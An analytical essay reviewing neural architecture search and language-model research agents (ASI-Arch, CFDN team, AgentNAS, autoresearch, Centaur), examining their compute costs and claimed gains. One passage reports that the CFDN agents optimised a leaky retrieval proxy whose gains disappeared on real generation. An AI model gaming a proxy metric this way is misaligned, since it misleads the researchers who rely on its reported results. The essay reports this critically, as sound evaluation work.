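Bender and colleagues, at Google, also ran one of the tests that most strongly favoured search. Their method, TuNAS, combines weight sharing with reinforcement learning. They tried it on ImageNet in three increasingly large spaces of mobile networks, each with a target speed. For random search, they drew 50 architectures close to the target speed and trained them separately, which used two to three times as much computation as TuNAS.

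| Search space | Possible designs | Random search, best of 50 (%) | TuNAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10^21 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Same, with filter numbers left open | 10^28 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| Based on MobileNetV3 | 10^43 | 73.5 | 75.2 |

Enlarging the search space hurt random search because it added many poor designs, which TuNAS could avoid. In the middle search space, the best of 250 random designs reached 74.8 percent accuracy on validation images, compared with 76.4 percent for TuNAS. If scores in that space followed a bell curve, the best of 250 should have come close to TuNAS, so good designs must be rarer than the curve implies.

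However, TuNAS hardly improved on the best existing networks. MobileNetV3, which combined search with human changes, reached 75.3 percent when Bender and colleagues retrained it, about the same as TuNAS in the third space. They also retrained MobileNetV2, a purely human design, and its accuracy rose from the published 72.0 percent to 73.3. ProxylessNAS's lead over MobileNetV2 fell from 2.6 points to 1.6, so over a third of the published lead had come from better training.

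Search suits phones because a human designer would have to redo the work for each chip. *MnasNet* (2018) describes a search that timed every candidate on a Pixel 1 phone. The search took 4.5 days on 64 TPU v2 devices, or about 6,900 device-hours. If a "device" means a board of four chips, as it often did at Google, the total is about 27,600 chip-hours.

White and colleagues conclude that random search does well in highly engineered spaces where many designs are strong, and badly in large, diverse ones. They also conclude that search has overtaken the best human designs on many tasks, including ImageNet, less-studied datasets, and problems with tight limits on memory or speed. But most of the papers they cite for this are the ones that introduced the searched networks, and such papers often changed the training recipe as well.

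The pattern continued in a 2026 test by Jeong and colleagues, where evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks within the same search space. They take this as a sign that the space contained many strong candidates.

### EfficientNet and its human rivals

EfficientNet is probably the best-known success of architecture search. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, reused the MnasNet search space but replaced the phone's speed with a count of operations. The search maximised

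$$\text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{operations}}{400 \text{ million}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

Doubling the operations multiplies this score by 0.95, so a network with twice as many operations needs about 5 percent higher accuracy (for example, 78.7 percent instead of 75) to get the same score. The search produced B0, which classified 77.1 percent of ImageNet images correctly with 0.39 billion operations per image. ResNet-50, a human design from 2015, had reached 76.0 percent with 4.1 billion.

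The larger EfficientNets, B1 to B7, came from a rule that people devised. Each time the computing budget roughly doubles, the rule multiplies the depth by 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image's height and width by 1.15. The number of operations grows with depth × width² × image size², so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. The largest network, B7, matched the 84.3 percent accuracy of the best earlier network with 8.4 times fewer parameters.

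Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, tried a different division of labour, in which people did the narrowing and the computer supplied statistics. They began with about 10^18 possible networks built from ResNet-style blocks, and repeated four steps:

1. Train 500 random networks from the current space for 10 epochs each.
2. Look for features that the good networks share.
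3. Turn one such feature into a rule that all networks must follow.
4. Sample the smaller space and check that its networks are at least as good.

"Designing Network Design Spaces" found that the layers of good networks widen roughly linearly with depth. Rules like this cut the space to about 3 × 10^8 designs, called RegNet. About 32 random draws from RegNet usually include a good network.

"Designing Network Design Spaces" estimates that 100 of its short training runs take as much computation as training one ResNet-50, which it reports took 12.2 hours on eight GPUs. Training 500 networks from the original design space and 500 from each of its five refinements would therefore take about 2,900 GPU-hours, excluding the many checks that followed.

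They then retrained the EfficientNets with the same plain recipe as their own networks:

| EfficientNet and RegNet of similar operation count | EfficientNet error, original recipe | EfficientNet error, plain recipe | RegNet error, plain recipe | Milliseconds for 64 images (EfficientNet / RegNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 and 400MF | 23.7% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 34 / 19 |
| B2 and 800MF | 20.2% | 23.4% | 23.7% | 68 / 22 |
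| B3 and 1.6GF | 18.9% | 22.5% | 22.0% | 114 / 39 |
| B5 and 8.0GF | 16.7% | 21.5% | 20.1% | 504 / 113 |

The searched networks did better at small sizes and worse at large ones. Using a different training recipe changed EfficientNet-B5's error by 4.8 points, over three times the difference between the two designs. The plain recipe may also have put the large EfficientNets at a disadvantage, since B5 did slightly worse than the smaller B4.

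Under this recipe, ResNet-50 had a lower error than B0 (23.2 percent) and took almost the same time to train (12.2 hours, compared with 11.7), although it does ten times as many operations. EfficientNets use a type of convolution that does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so a GPU spends much of its time waiting for data. The search did not penalize this, because its score was based on the number of operations and not on time.

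A year later, a Google team that included Barret Zoph, a pioneer of the early searches, trained the old ResNet with modern methods close to EfficientNet's (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting ResNets*). This alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0 to 82.2 percent. Two small human-designed changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4. After the team also changed how the network scales, one version matched EfficientNet-B6 at 84.0 percent, and each training step took 1.1 seconds instead of 3.0. EfficientNet-B7 was slightly more accurate than the team's largest network (84.7 percent compared with 84.4) but 2.9 times slower.

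Bello and colleagues argue that skipping the architecture search offsets the compute used in their scaling experiments. Those experiments covered up to 175 combinations of five widths, seven depths and five image sizes, with each network trained for 350 epochs. This was also a search, but people read the results and drew the scaling rules from them.

In 2022 researchers at Facebook and Berkeley published ConvNeXt, a network designed without automated search. They first raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 percent with a modern training recipe, then changed the design one step at a time, borrowing many ideas from Transformers. The final network reached 82.0 percent, compared with 81.3 for Swin, a leading image Transformer of similar size.

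### Which Transformer changes lasted?

In language modeling, people and search programs had a common starting point because both were trying to improve the Transformer. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google reimplemented dozens of proposed changes in one codebase and trained them under the same conditions. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly small changes or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests. The Evolved Transformer, which came from automated search, did not stand out, but most of the disappointing ideas were human ones. Narang and colleagues mostly kept the hyperparameters fixed, which may have hurt designs that needed different settings.

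Primer, another Google project of 2021, is a better example of a search result that lasted. David So and colleagues let evolution edit a Transformer written as a program of basic mathematical operations, so it could change the inside of a layer as well as the choice of layers. Most of the gain came from two changes. One added a small convolution to the attention layers. The other squared the output of the ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

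$$f(x) = \max(0, x)^2$$

At 500 million parameters, Primer needed a quarter of the training compute to reach the same quality as the original T5, a Google Transformer from 2019. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed about a third of the usual training compute to perform equally well on tasks with one worked example.

People later used the squared ReLU in the NanoGPT speedrun and in Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models. It was easy to adopt because it takes one line of code and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. But the search had produced it as part of a larger evolved program, and So and colleagues had to test that program's changes separately to find out which ones mattered.

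### The missing wages

Almost none of these studies recorded how long people worked. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the 2,900 GPU-hours of sampling for RegNet would cost 5,800 dollars, or 58 hours of a researcher's work at 100 dollars an hour. Split among the five people who wrote the RegNet paper, that is less than two working days each. Their labour almost certainly cost more than the sampling, but nobody can say by how much.

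The figures reported for automated search have the same gap. Yang and colleagues found that none of the methods they studied reported the time spent tuning the search's own settings. That tuning can multiply the total search time. Bender and colleagues typically needed seven searches to get a network of the right speed with earlier scoring formulas, but only one with a formula they later devised.

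Comparing an algorithm with random sampling can therefore show how well it uses its GPU-hours, but not whether it is cheaper than a human designer. Testing that would take a trial in which people and a program start from the same network, work on the same task and have the same total budget for wages and computing.

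## How do language-model agents design architectures?

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Mingkai Zheng and colleagues published *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* In their method, GENIUS, they describe a search space to GPT-4, ask for a design, report its accuracy, and ask for a better one. GPT-4 replaced the controller of the early searches, but it still chose from options that people had defined.

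In later systems, the language model writes the network's code instead of choosing from a predefined list of operations, so it can propose anything the code can express. It can also use knowledge of published work.

### Inside ASI-Arch

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ASI-Arch as "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". ASI-Arch searched for better forms of linear attention, starting from DeltaNet, which human researchers introduced in 2021 and made faster to train in 2024.

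DeltaNet's memory is a matrix $S$ of fixed size. Each token produces a key $k$, which works like an address, and a value $v$ to store there. The network reads what the memory already holds at that address and corrects part of the error:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the size of the correction. ASI-Arch tried to improve on this with a loop of language-model agents:

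1. **Researcher.** The program draws one parent design at random from the ten best so far, and four more from places 11 to 50 as examples. The researcher agent reads summaries of all five, writes a motivation for a change, and then writes the code.
2. **Checks.** Another language model compares the motivation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects repeats. Code checks reject designs whose cost grows faster than the square of the text length, or that let the network see the words it should predict.
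3. **Engineer.** This agent trains the network. If the code crashes, the agent gets the error log and has to repair it. The system stops runs that take two or three times as long as others.
4. **Analyst.** A third agent compares the result with those of the design's parent and siblings, and writes down what seems to have helped. It then looks up related lessons in a collection drawn from nearly 100 papers on linear attention.
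5. **Shared memory.** A database keeps the code, scores and analyses for all later rounds. Many searches run in parallel and share it. The list of best designs stayed fixed for the first 200 experiments, to encourage variety, and afterwards changed after every 50.

A fitness score decides which designs become parents:

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{loss}) + \sigma(\Delta_{benchmark}) + \text{judge}\right]$$

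The two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in benchmark score. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that magnifies small differences and flattens large ones. The last term is another language model's rating for novelty, complexity and correctness, on a scale where DeltaNet gets 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, gets 10. If the program divides that rating by ten, raising it from 5 to 8 adds 0.1 to the fitness without any change in measured performance.

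### From 1,773 experiments to five designs

| Stage | Designs | Model size and training data | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,773 | 20 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 10,000 |
| Beat DeltaNet on loss and benchmarks | 1,350 | | |
| Trained again at a larger size | about 400 | 340 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 10,000 |
| Accepted as "state of the art" | 106 | | |
| Final comparison | 5 | 340 million parameters, 15 billion tokens | not in the total |

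The search took 11.3 GPU-hours per candidate and 189 per accepted design. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $23 per candidate and $377 per accepted design, excluding language-model fees.

Most of those hours did not go into useful arithmetic. Training a small candidate takes an estimated 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens), which a GPU that sustains 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second can do in under seven minutes. The average experiment in the first stage took 5.6 GPU-hours, about 50 times as long. This is partly because small networks leave much of a large chip idle and the team did not write fast GPU routines for the new designs. Evaluation and failed attempts may account for some of the rest.

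### Testing the claims

In the first stage, 76 percent of the candidates beat DeltaNet, so doing so was not hard. Each candidate modified one of the ten best designs so far, so it inherited that design's gains and could beat DeltaNet even if the new modification was not an improvement. The candidates may also have benefited from being larger than DeltaNet. Liu, Nan and colleagues report that most designs had 400 to 600 million parameters, apparently counted at the larger scale, where DeltaNet has 340 million. They removed oversized designs only before the second stage.

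The benchmark scores were also noisy. In the first stage, each model answered 3,500 questions, 500 from each of seven tests. At an accuracy near 37 percent, the standard error is about 0.8 points, although part of it cancels when comparing models if they all answer the same questions. About a third of the accepted designs scored no more than 0.8 points above DeltaNet. One of them, SpectralContextMixer, has a worse loss and a worse score than DeltaNet at the small size in the published table, so it should have been rejected at the first stage unless the table has a misprint.

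Benchmark scores at the small size made up a third of the fitness, but they also did little to identify the best of the accepted designs. Across the roughly 100 designs in the table, the correlation between the benchmark gain at 20 million parameters and the gain at 340 million is close to zero. HyenaMAFR had the largest gain over Gated DeltaNet at the small size, 4.1 points, but gained 1.3 at the larger one. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter gained 0.4 at the small size and 2.5 at the larger one, the largest gain at that size. All of these designs had passed both cuts, which weakens any correlation, and training loss was more consistent between the two sizes than benchmark scores were.

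The abstract also claims a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of accepted designs rose linearly with GPU-hours. Any process in which each experiment has the same chance of passing a fixed threshold would produce a linear rise, including random sampling. The quality of the best design is a better measure of progress, and under random sampling it improves more and more slowly.

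Then there is the question of where the ideas came from. Another language model traced each component of each design to its most likely source:

| Source of the idea | All designs | Accepted designs |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Earlier experiments in the search | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Original ideas were rarer among the accepted designs than among all designs. The most common components were gates and convolutions, both long familiar. The five finalists share one basic design, which sends information along several short-range and long-range paths and uses learned gates to mix the results. Ideas drawn from earlier experiments made up a larger share among the accepted designs, and Liu, Nan and colleagues take this as proof that breakthroughs need analysis as well as borrowing. A 6.6-point difference in a language model's guesses about where ideas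 came from is weak evidence for that claim, and they did not run the search without the analyst to test it.

### The same search, a year later

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from largely the same team, reports the architecture search again, with the same 1,773 rounds and 1,350 candidates but now 105 accepted designs. The abstract still calls these designs state of the art, although the condition for acceptance was beating DeltaNet. The paper is not an independent replication, but it adds a much better test of the five finalists, with about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and six benchmarks that the search had not used.

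| Average accuracy (%) | 2025: 340M parameters, eight tests | 2026: 1.3B parameters, same eight tests | 2026: 1.3B parameters, six new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 46.54 | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 47.32 | 55.09 | 44.28 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 47.84 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 48.51 | 56.62 | 44.63 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 48.34 | 56.44 | 45.19 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 48.29 | 57.28 | 44.99 |
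| HierGateNet | 48.24 | 56.59 | 45.40 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 48.18 | 55.74 | 44.93 |

Over all fourteen tests at the larger size, FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points. Mamba2, a human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34, so Xu and colleagues describe the machine's gain as nearly three times the human one. This compares the best of five machine designs with a single human one. The five beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points on average, and one did worse than Mamba2. FusionGatedFIRNet beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the tests used in the search and by 0.25 on the new ones.

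The ranking of the human designs shows how unstable these averages are. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.78 points in 2025 and lost by 0.67 in 2026. Both differences come from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which Gated DeltaNet scored 7.9 points higher in 2025 and 6.6 points lower in 2026. Without BoolQ, the two designs are within about 0.2 points of each other in both years. BoolQ also accounted for over half of PathGateFusionNet's lead over DeltaNet in 2025. About 62 percent of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would have beaten every model in the 2025 comparison on BoolQ.

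FusionGatedFIRNet's advantage in 2026 doesn't depend on BoolQ. The best evidence for it is perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than a benchmark average. FusionGatedFIRNet scored 15.77, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet and 16.66 for Mamba2. The gap to DeltaNet is about 0.075 in loss per word, far more than the seed noise of 0.008 that researchers measured on a model of 300 million parameters. So the search found a better design than the one it started from. Whether that design is worth using depends on its speed. The finalists were trained on the same number of tokens as DeltaNet, but not with the same amount of computation, and Xu and colleagues warn that these designs may run slower than the best human ones even after engineers optimise them.

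### A team of 16 specialists

By contrast, Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tested only 63 candidates but trained each for much longer. They started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design from 2026.

The team consists of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each starts with a profile of about 2,000 words on one field, such as Bayesian filtering, cache design or streaming algorithms. Each agent keeps private notes and can read a shared record of proposals, reviews and results. In each of 80 iterations, one agent writes a proposal, two reviewers examine it, and a separate agent writes the code. The program then trains the network, and the proposer records what it learned from the result. Seventeen iterations ended without a usable evaluation because a proposal or its code failed.

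With so few experiments, it matters who gets the next one. After each agent has had one turn, the program picks the agent $i$ with the highest score

$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the agent's average reward and $N_i$ is the number of turns it has had. In both, the weight of a turn halves every 32 iterations. The reward for a turn is the amount by which the new design beats the best one known when the turn began, or zero if it doesn't. The second term favours agents that have had few turns, and the constant $c$, set at 0.25, controls how strongly.

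Late in the search, the weighted turns total about 38. An agent with four weighted turns and an average reward of 0.10 then scores 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34, the same as an agent with two weighted turns and no reward. In practice, the rule departs only slightly from strict rotation, and a successful agent gets perhaps twice as many turns as an unsuccessful one.

### What the team found

The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), appeared at iteration 68. It adds a vector $b$ to GDN2's memory matrix $S$. The matrix gives a different answer for each key, while the vector contributes the same information whatever the key. In outline, leaving out the gates and scaling factors:

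$$b' = b + \beta_b\,(v - b - Sk), \qquad S' = S + \beta_S\,(v - b' - Sk)\,k^\top$$

Suppose the correct value is 10, and the vector contributes 2 and the matrix 4, leaving an error of 4. If the vector corrects half of this error, its contribution rises to 4, leaving an error of only 2 for the matrix to correct. The name "context-first" refers to correcting the vector first.

Four agents contributed. One, with a background in linear attention, built on a human paper to add the vector. A second changed what the vector represents, and a third, a specialist in adaptive filtering, rescaled the correction. The next version updated the matrix first, which improved language modelling but worsened the other scores. After seeing that result, an agent with a background in predictive representations reversed the order.

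All candidates had the same training compute, so a design that needed more arithmetic per token was trained on fewer tokens. The team also rejected designs whose training steps took more than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. Both rules make the comparison fairer than ASI-Arch's. After the search, the team trained CFDN and three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters.

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
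|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding a planted fact (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Finding facts in real documents (%) | – | – | 32.52 | 33.41 |

At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN beat GDN2 and the other two human designs in every row. The improvements are small, however, and each model had one training run. GDN2 was the weakest of the four models on common-sense questions at that size. CFDN led it by 1.88 points on those questions, with over 40 percent of the lead coming from BoolQ, and led the best human design by 0.63 points.

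CFDN had shown a much larger improvement in the search's own tests, where it raised retrieval from 28.9 to 50.0 percent. The search scored designs by *utility*, the average of their gains in language modelling, common sense and retrieval, each divided by a fixed scale. The published scores imply that the retrieval gain accounts for about three quarters of CFDN's utility of 1.04.

The agents had optimised a proxy for retrieval that gave the model the first token of the answer and then the correct token after each prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. The proxy showed the biggest gain on the simplest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, where CFDN passed 98 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for GDN2. When the models had to write the answer themselves, CFDN got 1 percent right and GDN2 got 19 percent. CFDN's average still rose because it improved on some harder retrieval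 tasks.

Changing the objective also changes which designs the agents find. A separate search that rewarded only language modelling produced a design with a LAMBADA perplexity of 46.4, better than CFDN's 52.3, but the design scored worse than CFDN on common sense and retrieval.

### As much compute as one large run

The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives the following for CFDN's search and its larger test:

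**one candidate = 6 × 155 million × 13.5 billion ≈ 1.26 × 10^19 FLOP**

**63 candidates ≈ 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP**

**one 1.3-billion-parameter run = 6 × 1.3 billion × 87.2 billion ≈ 6.8 × 10^20 FLOP**

The whole search therefore used about as much training compute as one run at the larger size. Liu, An and colleagues use a fuller count that includes the output layer and the memory operations. It gives 1.56 × 10^19 FLOP per candidate, 9.8 × 10^20 for the search and about 7.3 × 10^20 for the larger run. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second per GPU, the search would take about 900 GPU-hours. That would cost about 1,800 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour, plus fees for using the language model.

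By the simple rule, ASI-Arch's two stages used about 10^21 FLOP in total. The CFDN search used a similar amount, but for 63 candidates rather than ASI-Arch's 1,773. Each CFDN candidate was trained with about 105 times as much compute as a small ASI-Arch candidate.

Training all four designs at 1.3 billion parameters to check the winner took about three times as much compute as the search that found it. For ASI-Arch, training the five finalists at that size took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly four times as much as the search. An organisation that would train models of this size anyway can treat the search as a small extra, but if it wants only evidence that a new design works, most of the compute goes to validation.

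### Did the organisation of the team matter?

Liu, An and colleagues repeated the search with one feature removed at a time:

| Version of the team | Candidates evaluated | Best utility | Designs that beat their parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63 | 1.04 | 9 of 41 |
| No specialist profiles | 67 | 0.54 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 65 | 0.56 | 5 of 32 |
| Turns in strict rotation | 68 | 0.76 | 15 of 46 |

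The team without profiles reached its best design at iteration 22 and never improved on it, which fits the idea that agents with the same background get stuck at the same point. But each version was run only once, and the outcome of a run depends on one or two lucky discoveries. The full system's designs beat their parents 22 percent of the time, less often than with strict rotation (33 percent) or without profiles (29 percent). Its advantage came instead from the chain of ideas that led to CFDN, and three quarters of CFDN's utility came from the flawed retrieval test. Several runs of each version would be needed to tell good organisation from luck, and these comparisons had already used more compute than the original search.

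Agents can also search independently, without seeing each other's results. According to Liu, An and colleagues, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, which Alberto Pepe and colleagues introduced in 2026, pool the designs of such agents. Independent agents can all run at once, but they cannot repair each other's ideas. Such repairs happened twice during the development of CFDN.

### Handing the search back to an algorithm

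A language model can also define the search space and leave the search to another algorithm. In AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, a language model first designs a complete network through trial and error. It then divides that network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, such as a different type of layer or an added normalisation step. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm searches the combinations, which can number 8^20, or about 10^18.

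The researchers tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, including classifying heart signals, removing cosmic rays from telescope images and predicting the results of chess games. It beat the best published result on 11, and the language model's first network had already done so on 10. For seven of the tasks, the model was given only a placeholder name, the shape of the data and the measure of success. It could examine the data, but it recognised only the chess task, so it can't have relied much on remembering published solutions to the others.

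Most of the improvement came from the language model. On the image task CIFARTile, the language model's own network had an error of 11.2 percent, which the evolutionary step lowered to 8.5 percent. When the team instead started from the human-designed ResNet-18 and ran 160 trials on slots built around it, the error was 22 percent.

Repeating the pipeline ten times on six tasks showed less benefit from that last step. It helped significantly on three tasks and made the average test result slightly worse on the other three. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the headline run cut the error from 45.1 to 38.7 percent, but the average over ten runs fell only from 47.4 to 45.2 percent. The step also needs a capable model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, designed good first networks but wrote faulty alternatives for some slots. On one language task, the search then raised the network's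 error from 2.4 to 52.9 percent.

The 17 AgentNAS searches cost $988 in total, an average of $58 each, and the language model accounted for 22 percent of that. The hardware was unusually cheap because a machine with eight old gaming cards rented for 65 cents an hour. The cards were busy for only about half of the hours the team paid for. AgentNAS used many more GPU-hours than a weight-sharing search. On the heart-signal task, it used 698 GPU-hours and reached an error score of 0.27, while a DARTS-based method used 140 GPU-hours on a faster card and reached 0.34. Tests that give agents and older algorithms the same budget are a better way to compare how well they search.

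### From architectures to data and learning rules

Nothing in ASI-Arch's loop is specific to architectures. Xu and colleagues applied a more general system, ASI-Evolve, to two other parts of model building. Like AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, ASI-Evolve can work on any problem whose answers a program can score.

To prepare training data, the agents wrote rules for cleaning 672 billion tokens of academic text. They tested each set of rules on 500 documents, and a language model scored 50 of the results from 1 to 10, so a trial required no training run. The final rules left 504 billion tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 percent on 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.2 percent on the original text and 42.4 percent on the best human-curated collection in the comparison.

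To design learning rules, the agents spent 300 rounds modifying GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for improving a model's reasoning. Ten variants beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters, and three of those also beat it across all the subjects tested on a 14-billion-parameter model. The best variant raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 20.0 to 31.7 percent, or three or four more correct answers out of 30.

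The cleaned text added 4.0 points, compared with 1.0 for the best new architecture. The models and benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent free to change any part of a model's training may do better by changing something other than the architecture.

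## Are language-model agents better searchers than classical algorithms?

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, drew wide attention with *autoresearch*. In this program, a language-model agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits a single file of about 630 lines that contains the network, the optimiser and the training loop. It then trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves; otherwise it discards the edit and tries another.

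In the first reported run, an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to Kahn (2026) in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the changes also helped a 24-layer one. The time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Critics replied that companies had been doing this for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy called the older architecture search "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code and learn from its experiments. But on Hacker News, a technology forum, he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent defaults to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". Another commenter thought Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the changes much faster.

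### Nine methods with the same budget

Fabio Ferreira and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each on Karpathy's task and ran each method three times. A program extracted 14 settings from his training script, and the researchers chose a range for each. Some settings are architectural, such as the number of layers and how far back each layer's attention reaches.

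Four of the methods are classical. Random search is one. TPE divides past trials into good and bad ones, and proposes settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad. SMAC predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. CMA-ES draws its proposals from a bell-shaped cloud in the space of settings:

$$x \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2 C)$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ its width and $C$ its shape. If large batches work well only with high learning rates, for example, $C$ stretches the cloud along the diagonal where both increase. CMA-ES moves and reshapes the cloud towards the settings that scored best.

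The language-model methods include an agent that chooses values for the 14 settings, an agent that edits the code freely, as in autoresearch, and LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict scores inside Bayesian optimisation. The table gives the average best score in bits per byte, where lower is better. Karpathy's settings give a score of about 0.991.

| Method | Best score | Runs that ran out of memory | Runs that fitted in memory |
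|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% | 282 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% | 284 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% | 282 |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% | 287 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% | 276 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% | 282 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% | 285 |
| LLAMBO, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% | 258 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% | 250 |
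| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% | 286 |

Ferreira and colleagues emphasize memory failures, which happen when a proposed model is too large for the GPU. But a failed run took less than 30 seconds, so it used little of the budget. The last column, calculated from their trial counts, shows that random search still got 250 successful runs, compared with 282 for TPE, a difference too small to explain the gap in scores.

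The failures are more useful as a sign of whether a method learns. LLAMBO had the full record of earlier trials, yet it ran out of memory nearly as often as random search. But the agent limited to 14 settings almost never ran out of memory and still had the worst score, because its consecutive proposals were too similar. The average distance between them was about a seventh of TPE's.

Editing the code helped the agent because it could make changes that none of the 14 settings allow. Code editing also required a capable model. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, the code-editing agent ended at 0.9910, about where it started. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced code that failed in around 90 percent of trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Qwen3.5-27B.

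Claude Opus 4.6 trailed TPE by 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between TPE's own runs, so the two tied. The paper's conclusion that even frontier models fall short of the best classical method is therefore too strong for Opus. The agents also worked without tools or access to papers, and the researchers switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. On the other hand, the budget excludes the time spent writing proposals, which favours the agents.

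### What the language model adds to Centaur

Centaur, the hybrid method, runs CMA-ES but consults a language model on 30 percent of trials. The model receives the centre, width and shape of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best configurations, the last 20 trials and the configuration that CMA-ES would try next. It can replace that configuration, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its distribution using the result of every trial, including those the model proposed.

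In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch size of 61. The language model changed these to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the way GPUs divide work. CMA-ES can discover these advantages only by trial and error, but they are described in the text that language models are trained on. The new configuration was the best so far in that run.

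Still, in the run that the paper examines closely, the language model's proposals set a new record less often than those of CMA-ES, with 6 improvements in 88 proposals (7 percent) compared with 18 in 187 (10 percent). The larger benefit was reliability, since the three runs of CMA-ES alone ended between 0.9741 and 0.9829, whereas Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B had a standard deviation of 0.0005.

Centaur ranks first, but its lead over TPE is uncertain. With Qwen3.5-27B, the lead is well within the noise. With Claude Opus 4.6, it is 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors. With three runs of each method, that is decent but not conclusive evidence.

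How often Centaur consults the model may matter as much as which model it uses. When it consulted the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B on 10 percent of trials, it scored 0.9744, close to its result with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 percent. When it consulted Qwen3.5-27B on 80 percent of trials, it scored 0.9902, barely better than the starting score. These variants had only two runs each.

### Do agents change the architecture or only the settings?

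*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed networks that detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on 16 H100 GPUs, using 3,227 GPU-hours of training. Each design combined a *backbone*, a ready-made network that turns video frames into numbers, with an *encoder*, a smaller network that learns to interpret the sequence. The agents also chose the loss function, learning rate and other settings.

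Li sorted the experiments into groups with the same backbone and encoder, and calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between the groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator measures how far each group's average $\bar{y}_g$ is from the overall average $\bar{y}$, weighted by the number of experiments $n_g$ in the group. The denominator is the total variation. Suppose one architecture scores 0.50 and 0.54 with two learning rates, and another scores 0.88 and 0.92. Then $\eta^2$ is 0.99, because nearly all the variation comes from the choice of architecture.

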